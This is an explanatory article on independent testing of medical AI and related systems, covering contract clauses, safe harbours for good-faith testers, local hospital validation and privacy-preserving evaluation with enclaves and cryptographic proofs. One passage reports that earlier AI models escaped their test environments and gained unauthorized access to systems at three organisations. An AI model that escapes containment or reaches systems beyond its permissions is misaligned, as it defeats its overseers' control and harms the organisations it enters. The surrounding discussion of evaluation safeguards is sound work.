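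Developers of self-driving cars similarly complain that outsiders will misread their data. California regulators collect reports of driverless cars that stop in traffic. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo argued that an expert must review each event by hand to be sure in every case whether a stopped car needed help from the company's remote staff.

NHTSA (2025) proposed a voluntary programme for automated vehicles that would include independent assessment of a company's safety case. In response, Auto Innovators (2025), a carmakers' trade association, asked who would count as an acceptable assessor, what evidence would be enough, and how the scheme would fit a system in which companies certify their own vehicles. It also wanted NHTSA to provide context for any data it published. These are reasonable points about how to run a programme, and NHTSA could address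 them without abandoning independent assessment.

An evaluator can deal with most of this by agreeing on the rules with the developer before the test. The developer can check the list of scanner models and age ranges against the product's approved uses without seeing any scans. The evaluator can then report results for supported and unsupported uses separately. If hospitals use the product in unsupported ways, the evaluator should include those results, since those patients depend on it too.

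A company may release a new version before an outsider has published results for the old one, so it could face criticism for a fault it has already fixed. The FDA also lets companies get certain planned changes authorized in advance, so that they don't need a new application for each.

But updates make the company's own published figures out of date too. The evaluator can name the version it tested and run the next one on the same cases, which costs far less than collecting new ones. To stop developers from tuning their systems to the test, the evaluator could space out the rounds, as NIST does, and replace some of the cases each year.

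### The cost of taking part

A hospital may store scans in an unusual format or run software that the developer's product doesn't support. An engineer then has to make the systems work together and help the evaluator when a case fails to load. If 20 hospitals each wanted a separate test and each test took two weeks of an engineer's time, the developer would lose 40 weeks of work, which would hurt a small company far more than a large one.

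If the hospitals agree on one test with a single interface, like NIST's, the same two weeks of work would serve all 20. The workload is therefore a good argument against many separate requests, but it also supports a shared public test.

Outside testing of general-purpose AI agents can also be dangerous because they can act on other computers. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from disclose.io, reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. Earlier models had escaped their test environments in July and gained unauthorized access to systems at three organisations. Anthropic now requires testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a secured environment that has no internet access by default. A program that reads a scan and returns a score does not pose this risk, so its developer cannot use this argument to keep control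 of testing.

### Patients' and passengers' data

Developers often hold records that they have no right to share, such as those collected under Apple's consent form. A company that licensed scans from a hospital may have promised to use them only for its own research, and a driverless car's cameras record passers-by without their consent.

The privacy of the people in a dataset is a strong reason not to publish it, and sometimes a strong reason not to show it to an evaluator. NTIA lists privacy among the main risks of outside access. It adds that researchers usually collect as little data as they can, disguise sensitive details before storing them and answer to an ethics board.

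Privacy is not a reason to refuse a test on held-back data, though, because such a test never uses the developer's own records.

The privacy argument is stronger for self-driving cars. An authority can do its own test drives, as the Dutch RDW did, but serious crashes are too rare for it to observe many. It needs the company's logs from millions of miles of driving, which may show where passengers went. An inspector can read these on the company's premises or with faces and addresses removed. Deciding what the public should see is harder, and Waymo has gone to court to keep some of what it told California regulators confidential.

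### Contracts that forbid publishing results

A developer can let customers test its product and still control what they say about it. In 1983, for example, David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Larry Ellison, who ran Oracle, reportedly tried to get DeWitt fired. Oracle then added a term to its licence that barred customers from publishing test results without its permission. Other database companies copied the term, which programmers call a DeWitt clause.

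There is a reasonable argument for the clause. A database has many settings, and a tester who chooses them badly, or who works for a rival, can make a good product look slow. Testers of medical AI can easily make a similar mistake, for example by setting the threshold for a positive result at a level the developer never recommended. But a company with a veto can block accurate results as easily as careless ones, and it has the most reason to block the ones buyers need. The published results will then make the product look better than it is.

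Some companies take a less drastic approach. Amazon's cloud business has let customers publish comparisons if the customers include everything needed to repeat the test and let Amazon test their products in return. Although a hospital could not publish its patients' scans, it could publish the test settings and let a second evaluator repeat the test.

US law restricts these clauses only in some cases. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, from using one, mainly because its wording misled customers about their rights. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids bans on reviews in standard contracts that individuals cannot negotiate, so it does not cover a contract that a hospital negotiates with a developer.

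Health records software is subject to a stronger rule. Hospitals had complained that their contracts stopped them from sharing screenshots or discussing faults that put patients at risk. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits companies that want federal certification for their health software from stopping customers from discussing matters such as its usability, its security and their experience of using it. Companies can still protect some intellectual property. The certification scheme mainly covers electronic health records, so a separate product that reads scans usually falls outside the rule. Congress could extend the rule to AI devices without making any developer reveal its code.

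The terms of service for general-purpose AI can go further and forbid some of the testing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined seven leading developers of generative AI and found that none fully protected outside researchers. For example, companies' terms barred testers from getting around a model's safeguards, even to find out what harm that could cause. Testers who broke the terms could lose their accounts or face legal action.

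### Legal protection for good-faith testers

More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a "safe harbor" to protect people who test AI systems in good faith. Under the legal part of the proposal, a company would promise not to sue testers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical part, it would promise not to suspend their accounts, because a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit can still lose access to the system, as AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* explains.

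Developers can reply that people with bad motives will call themselves researchers. To address this, the proposal would protect only testers who disclose flaws responsibly and can justify their conduct afterwards. The two sides also disagree about who should judge good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision entirely to themselves, which leaves testers with little protection if the company dislikes their findings.

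The main advance in the United States in 2026 was a voluntary, standard safe harbour for AI research, which HackerOne (2026) published in January. HackerOne runs schemes that reward outsiders for finding security flaws. Companies that adopt the safe harbour agree not to take legal action against good-faith testers and to support them if someone else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The protection covers only the company's own systems, and copying a system to build a competing product may count as bad faith. The exception for copying addresses the developers' most serious objection and does not rule out an accuracy test.

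Government protection is narrower. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it covers only security research, which does not normally include testing whether a system misses tumours.

Copyright law is another obstacle. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass digital locks on software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time. Researchers asked for one to study the trustworthiness of AI, and NTIA supported a version of it. In 2024 the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, advised against it. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that she attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their platforms, not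 to the ban on bypassing locks.

Despite the refusal, several common research techniques do not violate section 1201 on the Copyright Office's reading, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Other techniques might, and other laws still apply. An evaluator who runs a licensed copy of a scan reader in the ordinary way does not bypass any access control.

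The next Section 1201 exemptions will take effect in October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) announced in October that the Office would recommend renewing every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which now needs a full review. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, names Philips and AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, among the opponents. AdvaMed argued that manufacturers license their servicing software separately from the device. The dispute is about repair, but it shows that manufacturers will fight to control access to software in machines hospitals already own.

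Europe has moved slowly too. Latvia consulted on a legal safe harbour for security researchers in summer 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*. In Britain, an amendment before the House of Lords would only have required ministers to report on whether such researchers need a defence in law. The committee had not reached it by early September.

Most of these measures suit people who test chatbots, because anyone can open an account with a chatbot company. A promise not to sue does little to help a researcher who cannot get a copy of a hospital's scan-reading software. That researcher needs a hospital whose licence allows outside testing and publication of the results, and the hospital has the most power to insist on those terms before it buys the software.

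## The case for checking systems where they are used

A hospital that secures those terms can test the software on its own patients, and some researchers think this matters more than any central test. The hospital needs to know how well the product reads scans of its own patients from its own machines, and what its staff do with the answers, whereas an independent laboratory can measure how well the product reads the laboratory's cases. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) state this view in the title of their article, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*.

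### Why a good result may not carry over

Youssef and colleagues argue that researchers should follow an external validation with a study of whether the model is useful in real care, but rarely do, so the external validation becomes the final test. Researchers often choose the validation data because it is available, not because it resembles data from the hospitals that will use the model. A model that passes on one or a few such datasets then gets a reputation for working everywhere.

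Many medical models may not work equally well everywhere, because they rely on information about how a hospital works as well as about the patient's body. A model that predicts which patients will be readmitted may use the length of their stay, which depends partly on local habits. Youssef and colleagues say that if such a model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how. Staff at different hospitals also respond differently to the same alert, so a model can be equally accurate in two hospitals but useful in only one.

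Youssef and colleagues' main example is a model from Epic, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After critics questioned how well the model worked locally, Epic said it would tune it to each hospital's patients. Youssef and colleagues take this as a move away from one model for everybody.

The argument also applies to systems that read scans, though it is weaker there because a bleed in the brain looks much the same anywhere. Image models can still learn patterns that reflect local practice. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* describes a public image collection in which 80% of patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube. A model trained on these images may learn to recognise the tube. It could raise a false alarm for a patient with some other tube, and miss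 a collapsed lung that nobody has treated yet.

The share of a system's alerts that are correct also depends on how common the disease is locally. Suppose a system has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If 10% of patients have the disease, half of its alerts are correct. If 2% have it, only about 16% are. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, warn hospitals to expect a lower share of correct alerts than in the test that supported FDA clearance, because a disease is often rarer among their patients. A hospital could calculate this particular effect from a central test's results and its own disease rate, without running the software.

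Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that one good external result is not enough, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. But later papers have not accepted that local checks should replace external validation. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it, and says researchers must repeat it as patients and care change. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends matching the test to the planned use. Local testing may be enough to show whether a model stays accurate at a single institution, but external validation is particularly important if the model must work elsewhere.

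A commercial product has to work in many hospitals, so by that reasoning it needs both. The disagreement is also smaller than the paper's title suggests. A hospital's local check is also an external validation if the hospital supplied none of the training data. Youssef and colleagues reject validating a product once, somewhere else, and treating the result as permanent. A central test would still save hundreds of hospitals from each having to find out that a product is poor.

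### How a hospital checks a product it has bought

Suppose a hospital is buying a system that flags bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The hospital first needs a set of past scans that the developer has never had. The safest choice is every head scan from a fixed period, because staff who pick cases by hand tend to pick clear ones. The set should cover all the hospital's scanners and the full range of its patients.

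The number of bleeds matters more than the number of scans. With 100 bleeds and a true sensitivity of 90%, the measured sensitivity will usually be within about six percentage points of the true value. If 2% of scans show a bleed, the hospital needs 5,000 scans to find 100. It can save work by adding bleeds from earlier years, but a larger share of alerts will then be correct than in normal use.

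Next, the hospital sets the reference answer for each scan before anyone sees the software's output. Two radiologists might read each scan separately, with a third to settle disagreements. Using the original report as the reference takes less work, but the report omits whatever the first radiologist missed. For a model that predicts illness, the hospital must also decide what counts as a case and how early a warning has to come, because even a correct alert is useless if the doctor has already started treatment.

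If the results on old scans are good enough, the hospital can connect the software to its live systems in what Youssef and colleagues call silent mode. The software processes each new patient's data and the hospital records the output, but the staff treating the patient do not see it. A hospital without suitable old records can start with silent mode, as researchers did with a model that predicted which COVID-19 patients would get worse. Silent mode also exposes practical faults, such as scans that never reach the software.

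The hospital can use the recorded scores to choose the alert threshold. For 5,000 scans with 100 bleeds, the choice might look like this:

| Threshold | Bleeds flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 980 | 9% |
| Middle | 90 | 490 | 16% |
| High | 80 | 147 | 35% |

Moving from the middle to the high threshold avoids 343 false alarms but misses ten more bleeds. That tradeoff may be acceptable if the software only moves urgent scans up the queue and a radiologist reads every scan. It would be much harder to defend if nobody looked at the unflagged scans for days. Some products have a fixed threshold, so the hospital can only accept it or turn the product down.

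The hospital should confirm its choice of threshold on later patients, because the one that looks best on one set of scans does so partly by luck. Youssef and colleagues recommend adjusting the model itself with data from the silent period. The adjusted model should also be tested on later patients, since the patients used to adjust it can't provide a fair test. A hospital usually can't make that adjustment alone, because the developer keeps the weights secret. If the developer tunes the product separately for each customer, a central test of the standard version is weaker evidence of how each customer's version performs.

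Silent running cannot show how staff will react to the alerts. The hospital can learn that by switching the system on for a few doctors first and measuring, for example, whether patients with bleeds get treatment sooner.

After that, it has to watch for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or working practices change. Coombs and colleagues give the example of an AI system that agrees less often with radiologists after a scanner software upgrade. Staff can find the cause by separating the results by scanner and software version, then raise it with the developer.

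Small numbers make drift hard to see. A hospital with 1,000 head scans a month would have about 20 bleeds, so a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would mean two more misses, which could easily be chance. Tracking the share of scans the software flags can reveal a change sooner. That share would be about 12% at the middle threshold, and a jump to 16% in one month would be very unlikely to be chance. The jump would show that something had changed, but not whether the software had become less accurate.

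A model that predicts illness can also seem to get worse when staff act on its alerts and help patients. If a nurse responds to a sepsis alert and prevents the sepsis, the records show a false alarm.

### A registry of radiology AI in use

Small hospitals could learn more by pooling their results. The American College of Radiology (2024), the US radiologists' professional society, launched a registry called Assess-AI for this purpose. Coombs and Nierengarten work for the college and Cook holds a post on one of its commissions, so their article partly promotes the registry.

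According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each site submits the AI system's results, the text of the radiologist's report, the patient's demographic details, and technical information about the scan, including the scanner's maker. Sites remove identifying details first, and the only protected health information they must send is the date of the scan. Fees run from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, and sites new to the college's registries pay another $500.

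The registry needs a reference answer for every scan, but radiologists could not re-read them all, so a language model reads each original report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist reported a bleed. The registry compares this answer with the AI system's result and calculates how often the two agree. Sites can follow their own agreement rate over time, compare it with national figures and similar facilities, and open the cases where the AI system's result differs from the report. According to the American College of Radiology, the registry covered 12 uses by 2026, including brain bleeds, blood clots in the lung, neck fractures and breast density.

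Agreement with the report is a weak substitute for accuracy. The college calls its reference answer "surrogate ground truth" and accepts that language models can make mistakes, but a larger problem is that the radiologist may be wrong. If the radiologist and the software both miss a bleed, the registry records agreement. A radiologist who sees the software's answer before writing the report may also just follow it. Like accuracy, agreement is a poor measure when a disease is rare, because software that never flagged a bleed would still agree with the radiologist on nearly every scan. The registry is more useful for detecting that a product has changed than for measuring how good it is.

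In 2026 the college also approved guidance, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, on testing AI locally before use, monitoring it afterwards and deciding when to stop using it. A separate scheme recognises facilities that attest to following such practices. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined.

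### Which hospitals do the checking

Local checks take time that many hospitals do not have. If two radiologists each spend five minutes on each of 500 scans, they need a combined 83 hours for one product, in addition to the time engineers need to connect the software.

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published national figures on hospitals' use of predictive models in *Health Affairs* in 2025, based on a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models built into their electronic records. Of these, 61% had checked the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, meaning whether a model works worse for some groups of patients. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public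 Health, hospitals that relied on outside developers were less likely to check their models than hospitals that built their own. Hospitals that relied on outside developers also knew less about how their models were made.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the next year's survey for the US government. The share of hospitals that had checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and for bias from 44% to 57%. The averages hide large differences in 2024:

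| Type of hospital | Checked accuracy | Checked bias |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Uses the leading records supplier | 80% | 64% |
| Uses another supplier | 52% | 45% |

The gap between hospitals in larger systems and independent hospitals widened over a year. Hospitals in larger systems improved by ten points on accuracy, while independent hospitals went from 44% to 41%, a fall small enough to be due to chance.

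These figures probably overstate how well hospitals check AI. One person answered for each hospital, and about half of those invited responded. The survey also did not measure the quality of the checks, so a quick look at a few dozen patients could count the same as months of silent running. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* describes interviews with 25 health-system executives. Of their organisations, 92% evaluated outside AI products before use, but only 11 of the 25 had somewhere to test them. The sample is tiny, but the gap suggests that "evaluation" often means a short pilot or a demonstration by the developer.

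The national surveys also covered models inside patient records, which differ from the scan readers that make up most FDA authorizations. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret images in 2025, but nobody seems to have counted how many of those hospitals test it.

Nong told Tradeoffs (2025), a health policy podcast, that the findings do not indicate major clinical risks, because hospitals have quality and legal staff who watch over patient care. She worries more about models for scheduling and billing, which get less scrutiny. But she also said that a hospital without the means to test must either use tools it cannot check or go without tools that might help. She suggests copying the regional centres that helped poorer hospitals adopt electronic records. Hospitals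 could then share experts and still test tools on local patients, which seems more realistic than expecting every rural hospital to hire data scientists.

### What a single hospital cannot find out

A hospital usually installs one product for each task, so checking it does not show whether a competitor would have done better. Comparing results between hospitals does not solve this. If one product has a sensitivity of 90% in a city hospital and another has 85% in a rural one, the difference may come from the patients or the scanners. A fair comparison requires running both products on the same scans, but few hospitals would connect several systems just to choose one.

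A single hospital may also check too few scans to find patterns in rare failures. Suppose a product makes a dangerous error on one scan in 10,000. A hospital that checks 5,000 scans has a 61% chance of seeing no such error, and if it sees one, it can't tell whether the error is part of a pattern. A hundred such hospitals would together expect to find 50 errors, enough to notice if they all involved patients with a certain implant, for example. A registry could reveal that pattern, provided the errors could be identified from the radiologists' reports.

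Hospitals also tend not to share what they learn. A hospital's contract may forbid publication, and even if it doesn't, the hospital has little reason to write up a fault in a product it has stopped using. The next customer then has to find the same fault itself. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI only partly fixes this. Its combined national figures can show a hospital that its system agrees with radiologists less often than average, but not which product to buy instead.

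## How a test can keep both the model and the data secret

Comparing competing products or finding rare failures requires testing several companies' models on cases from many hospitals. Some researchers argue that an evaluator can run such tests without seeing the models or showing the developers the cases. In 2026 Google let outsiders test one of its commercial language models in roughly this way.

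### Why evaluators need secrecy too

In their March 2025 paper, Bucknall and colleagues argued that evaluators need privacy just as much as developers do. They define the mutual privacy problem with sets. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. P_E and R_E are the same things for the evaluator. The problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

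P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need something the developer wants to hide. The developer, in turn, wants to be sure that the evaluator keeps to the agreed limits and protects the model. The simplest way to check is to watch the evaluator work, but that exposes the test cases, which the developer otherwise has no obvious need to see.

Outside evaluators of general-purpose AI usually send their questions to the developer's own server. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to keep no record of what they send, but an evaluator can't verify that they keep it. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic method that would prove a server was not logging the questions. Evaluators also can't easily insist on better terms, because the tests are voluntary and the developer can withdraw.

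One objection is that a developer who knows the evaluator's methods can help. After an outside group tested one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own systems, but they would still rather give the evaluator more information about the model than show the developer the test, even if the evaluator then wastes time rediscovering known faults. The evaluator of a system that reads scans should lose little time, since the developer can explain the image format and the recommended threshold beforehand.

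### Four ways to run the test

The main methods differ in whom the two sides have to trust:

| Method | Whom the parties must trust | What each side learns | Main cost | What the method proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | The third party, with both the model and the cases | Whatever the third party passes on | Staff, security and contracts | Nothing beyond the third party's word |
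| Test at each hospital | Each hospital, to guard the model and report honestly | The developer learns the scores, and the hospital holds a copy of the model | Computers and staff at every site | Nothing beyond each hospital's word |
| Secure enclave | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the machine | Whatever the approved code releases | Legal agreements and code review | Which software ran |
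| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody, if the proof software is sound | The developer sees the cases, and the evaluator usually sees the outputs and the general type of model | Heavy computing for the developer | That one fixed model gave these outputs on these cases |

A trusted third party can take the model from its developer and the data from its owner, run the test and report the score. This requires no new technology. NIST's face recognition tests are a simpler version, because NIST owns the photographs and only the developers have to trust it. Researchers in England compared eye-screening products inside a trusted research environment, a locked computer system where software can run on patient data that never leaves it. Bucknall and colleagues expect political difficulties, because developers would have to give up some control and both sides would have to agree on a competent, unbiased intermediary.

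If hospitals are unwilling to send their data anywhere, evaluators can send them the model instead. With MedPerf, a free platform from the engineering consortium MLCommons, each hospital converts its scans to a common format, downloads the model, runs it on its own computers and returns the scores. The method suits rare diseases, for which no single hospital has enough cases. MLCommons reported that 51 institutions had registered data by August 2024 for a study of AI on scans of patients treated for glioblastoma, a rare brain tumour.

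Testing at many hospitals also shows how accuracy varies between them better than testing on one central collection would. But the developer has to give every participating hospital a copy of its software, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a surprising result comes from the model or from the way one hospital labelled its scans. A company with a valuable product may well be less willing than an academic group to hand out copies of its model, which is the main reason for adding an enclave.

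### An enclave test from start to finish

Chip makers designed secure enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company but don't want it to read their data. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and gives the customer evidence of which software is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how to extend this protection to two parties who are keeping secrets from each other. Suppose a company has a system that reads mammograms, and a hospital has 1,000 scans that the company has never seen.

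One of the parties rents a machine with a suitable processor and graphics chip. The renter can switch it off but has no other special power over it. The machine has no working keyboard, screen or remote login, so nobody can change the software once it is running.

As the machine starts, each layer of its software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control, beginning with the basic start-up code and ending with the testing program. A hash is a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint for a file. Changing one character of the program produces a completely different hash.

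The chip then signs a report of these measurements, a step known as attestation. It derives its signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The report includes an encryption key created when the machine started, so the company and the hospital can send files that only the software described in the report can open.

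Each side checks the report itself. It sends a random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new, and compares the measurements with the values it expects. A hash alone would only show that the machine was running some fixed program, not what the program does, so the software should be open source and compile to an identical file for everyone. Even one honest person who compiles it and gets a different hash can then expose a substitution.

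They also have to approve the code that the company adds to run the model and the code that the hospital adds to score it. They can write and test this code using dummy models and made-up scans. Each can black out any secret parts of its own code, and a program then checks that the hidden lines call only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send data out of the machine.

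The company and the hospital wait for these checks before uploading the encrypted model and the encrypted scans. The enclave decrypts them, runs the model on each scan and compares the answers with the hospital's diagnoses. Throughout the run, the chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key that exists only inside the hardware.

The enclave then releases the result that both sides approved to one or both of them. Keeping the result short limits how much private information can leak. If 100 of the 1,000 women have cancer, the number of cancers flagged can take 101 values and the number of healthy women left unflagged can take 901. Together, the two numbers have 91,001 possible combinations, or less than 17 bits of information, so even code designed to leak a scan or the model's weights could reveal almost nothing through them. The developer can still learn from the score, so it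 should not be able to submit dozens of versions and keep the one that scored best by luck.

Finally, the machine shuts down and the chip destroys the temporary key. Any encrypted data left behind is then unreadable.

The two sides still have to trust the chip maker, whose lowest-level code is secret, and hope that the software contains no serious flaw. Trask and colleagues are probably too confident when they say that a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, unless it colluded with the chip maker. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. Someone who stole such a key could fake an attestation report. The attack is impractical for an outsider on the internet, but staff at the data centre could carry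 it out, so the security of the test also depends on who owns the data centre.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose stronger hardware for agreements between rival states. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, openly designed processor that checks what the chip does. Opening the case would erase its keys. They list private evaluations of AI models among the uses, but the design is still a proposal, and a hospital testing a mammogram reader has little need for protection against a hostile government.

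### The pilots so far

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran an early test in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Neither side risked anything valuable, because GPT-2, an old public language model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The institute could also see the model's full design, though not its weights, and a developer might not accept that for a proprietary model.

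The first use close to medical products came in 2026, when MLCommons and Google Cloud put MedPerf inside Google's enclaves. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reported in August that developers could have a model tested on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code. Trask and colleagues describe an evaluation of encrypted medical imaging models on this system. The enclaves remove developers' main worry about MedPerf, which was that every hospital would hold a readable copy of the model. But the scans have to be sent, encrypted, to a cloud computer, so a hospital whose rules forbid patient data from leaving the premises would still need permission.

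Later that month Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial language models. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, presented it as the first of its kind for a proprietary model of this class. *Double Blind Evals* gives the details. MLCommons supplied questions that no model had processed, taken from the reserve set of its AILuminate safety test, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, encrypted the questions, and its staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own secret questions about harmful content in Singapore.

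OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. This is an advance on 2024 because both sides brought something they wanted to protect. However, *Double Blind Evals* contains no scores, so it is evidence only about the procedure, not the model's safety.

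The protection was also weaker than the design calls for. Google's software for running Gemini uses secret functions that are not in open-source libraries, and replacing them would have been too much work for the pilot, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code or check it against an approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not exactly reproduce part of the enclave's operating software, because Google builds it with private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

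This matters more because Google owned both the cloud and the model. An enclave normally protects customers' data from a cloud company that has little interest in it, but here the cloud company was the one party the evaluators wanted to keep from seeing the questions. There is no sign that Google looked, and it had good reasons not to, but the evaluators were relying on its honesty more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests.

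The published account also comes from the people who ran the pilot. Of the paper's 30 authors, 15 list Google as an employer, including Trask, who also works with OpenMined, and the rest belong to other organisations that took part. The paper describes the weaknesses frankly, but an outside security team has more reason to look for ones it missed.

Trask and colleagues conclude that computing is no longer the main obstacle. The chip maker Nvidia says its enclaves slow computing by less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort, and would take even more if every hospital had to negotiate with every developer. A standard contract and standard scoring software would probably save more time than faster chips.

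Medical products should be easier to test this way than Gemini. An image model with 25 million weights takes up about 50 megabytes, while the graphics chip in the pilot had 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers often build such models with open-source tools, so they would have fewer functions to hide. The company and the hospital could also rent the machine from a cloud firm that has no stake in the result.

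### Replacing trusted hardware with mathematics

Some cryptographic methods, such as secure multi-party computation, do not depend on a chip maker. Each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking pieces and gives the other side one piece of each number. Suppose a pixel in a scan has the value 130. The hospital picks a random number, say 4,711, keeps it, and sends the developer 130 − 4,711, which is −4,581. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed limit, so the piece the developer receives reveals nothing about the pixel. The developer splits the model's weights in the same way. Each side's computer can add its pieces on its own, but multiplying the secret numbers requires the two computers to exchange more random-looking messages, and a large image model does billions of multiplications per picture.

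Rajore and colleagues measured how much time this secrecy adds. They ran public models on an ordinary graphics chip, on the same type of chip in enclave mode, and with EzPC, a multi-party computation system. The totals below multiply the time they measured per case by the number of cases.

| | Ordinary chip | Enclave | EzPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model, 10,000 pictures | 5.5 seconds | 5.8 seconds | 55 minutes |
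| Data sent | 0.69 GB | 0.69 GB | 3,167 GB |
| Language model, 5,153 texts | 4.6 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 17.6 hours |
| Data sent | 26 GB | 26 GB | 198,997 GB |

An hour is reasonable for a test that happens once a year. The data traffic is a bigger problem. The researchers' two machines were linked at 24 gigabits per second. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the data for the image test would take about seven hours. The pictures were also only 224 pixels square, and a full-size mammogram can have more than 200 times as many pixels. EzPC also requires both sides to know the model's general design, and its fastest versions assume that each side runs the agreed program faithfully.

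A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that its secret model produced the reported results. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) built a system that works for many kinds of model. Some of the researchers worked for EZKL, which makes the software they used.

The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, which commits it to one model. For each test case, it runs the model and creates a proof that a model with that hash gave that answer. The checker can verify this proof without seeing the weights. To make the proof, the software turns each step of the calculation into equations and combines these into polynomials, which match only if every step is correct. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so the checker only needs to compare them at one random point, which a typical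 system chooses from about 10^76 possibilities. If d is 10 million, an incorrect calculation has about a 1 in 10^69 chance of passing.

Proofs are quick to check, but in 2024 they were slow to create. South and colleagues needed 3.1 seconds per case for an image model with about 20,000 weights. For a language model with 250,000 weights, they needed 46 minutes to prove a single step, which produces one word or part of a word. The key for making that proof filled 219 gigabytes, but anyone could check the proof in under three seconds. These figures are now mainly historical, because specialised software has since handled models with billions of weights.

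The larger drawback for medical testing is that the developer has to see the cases, because it must run the model on them to create the proof. In the standard version, the cases are also public. A developer could train on the test cases and then produce a valid proof that its model scores 99%. The proofs also reveal the model's general type, but the developer can keep individual answers secret by adding a further proof that discloses only the total score.

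South and colleagues also consider a test on data that the developer keeps private. For example, the developer could publish a hash of 5,000 secret scans and prove that its model classifies 94% of them correctly. Outsiders would then know that the developer had not invented the number, but not whether the scans were easy to classify. The researchers accept that such a result is "information-free in a vacuum".

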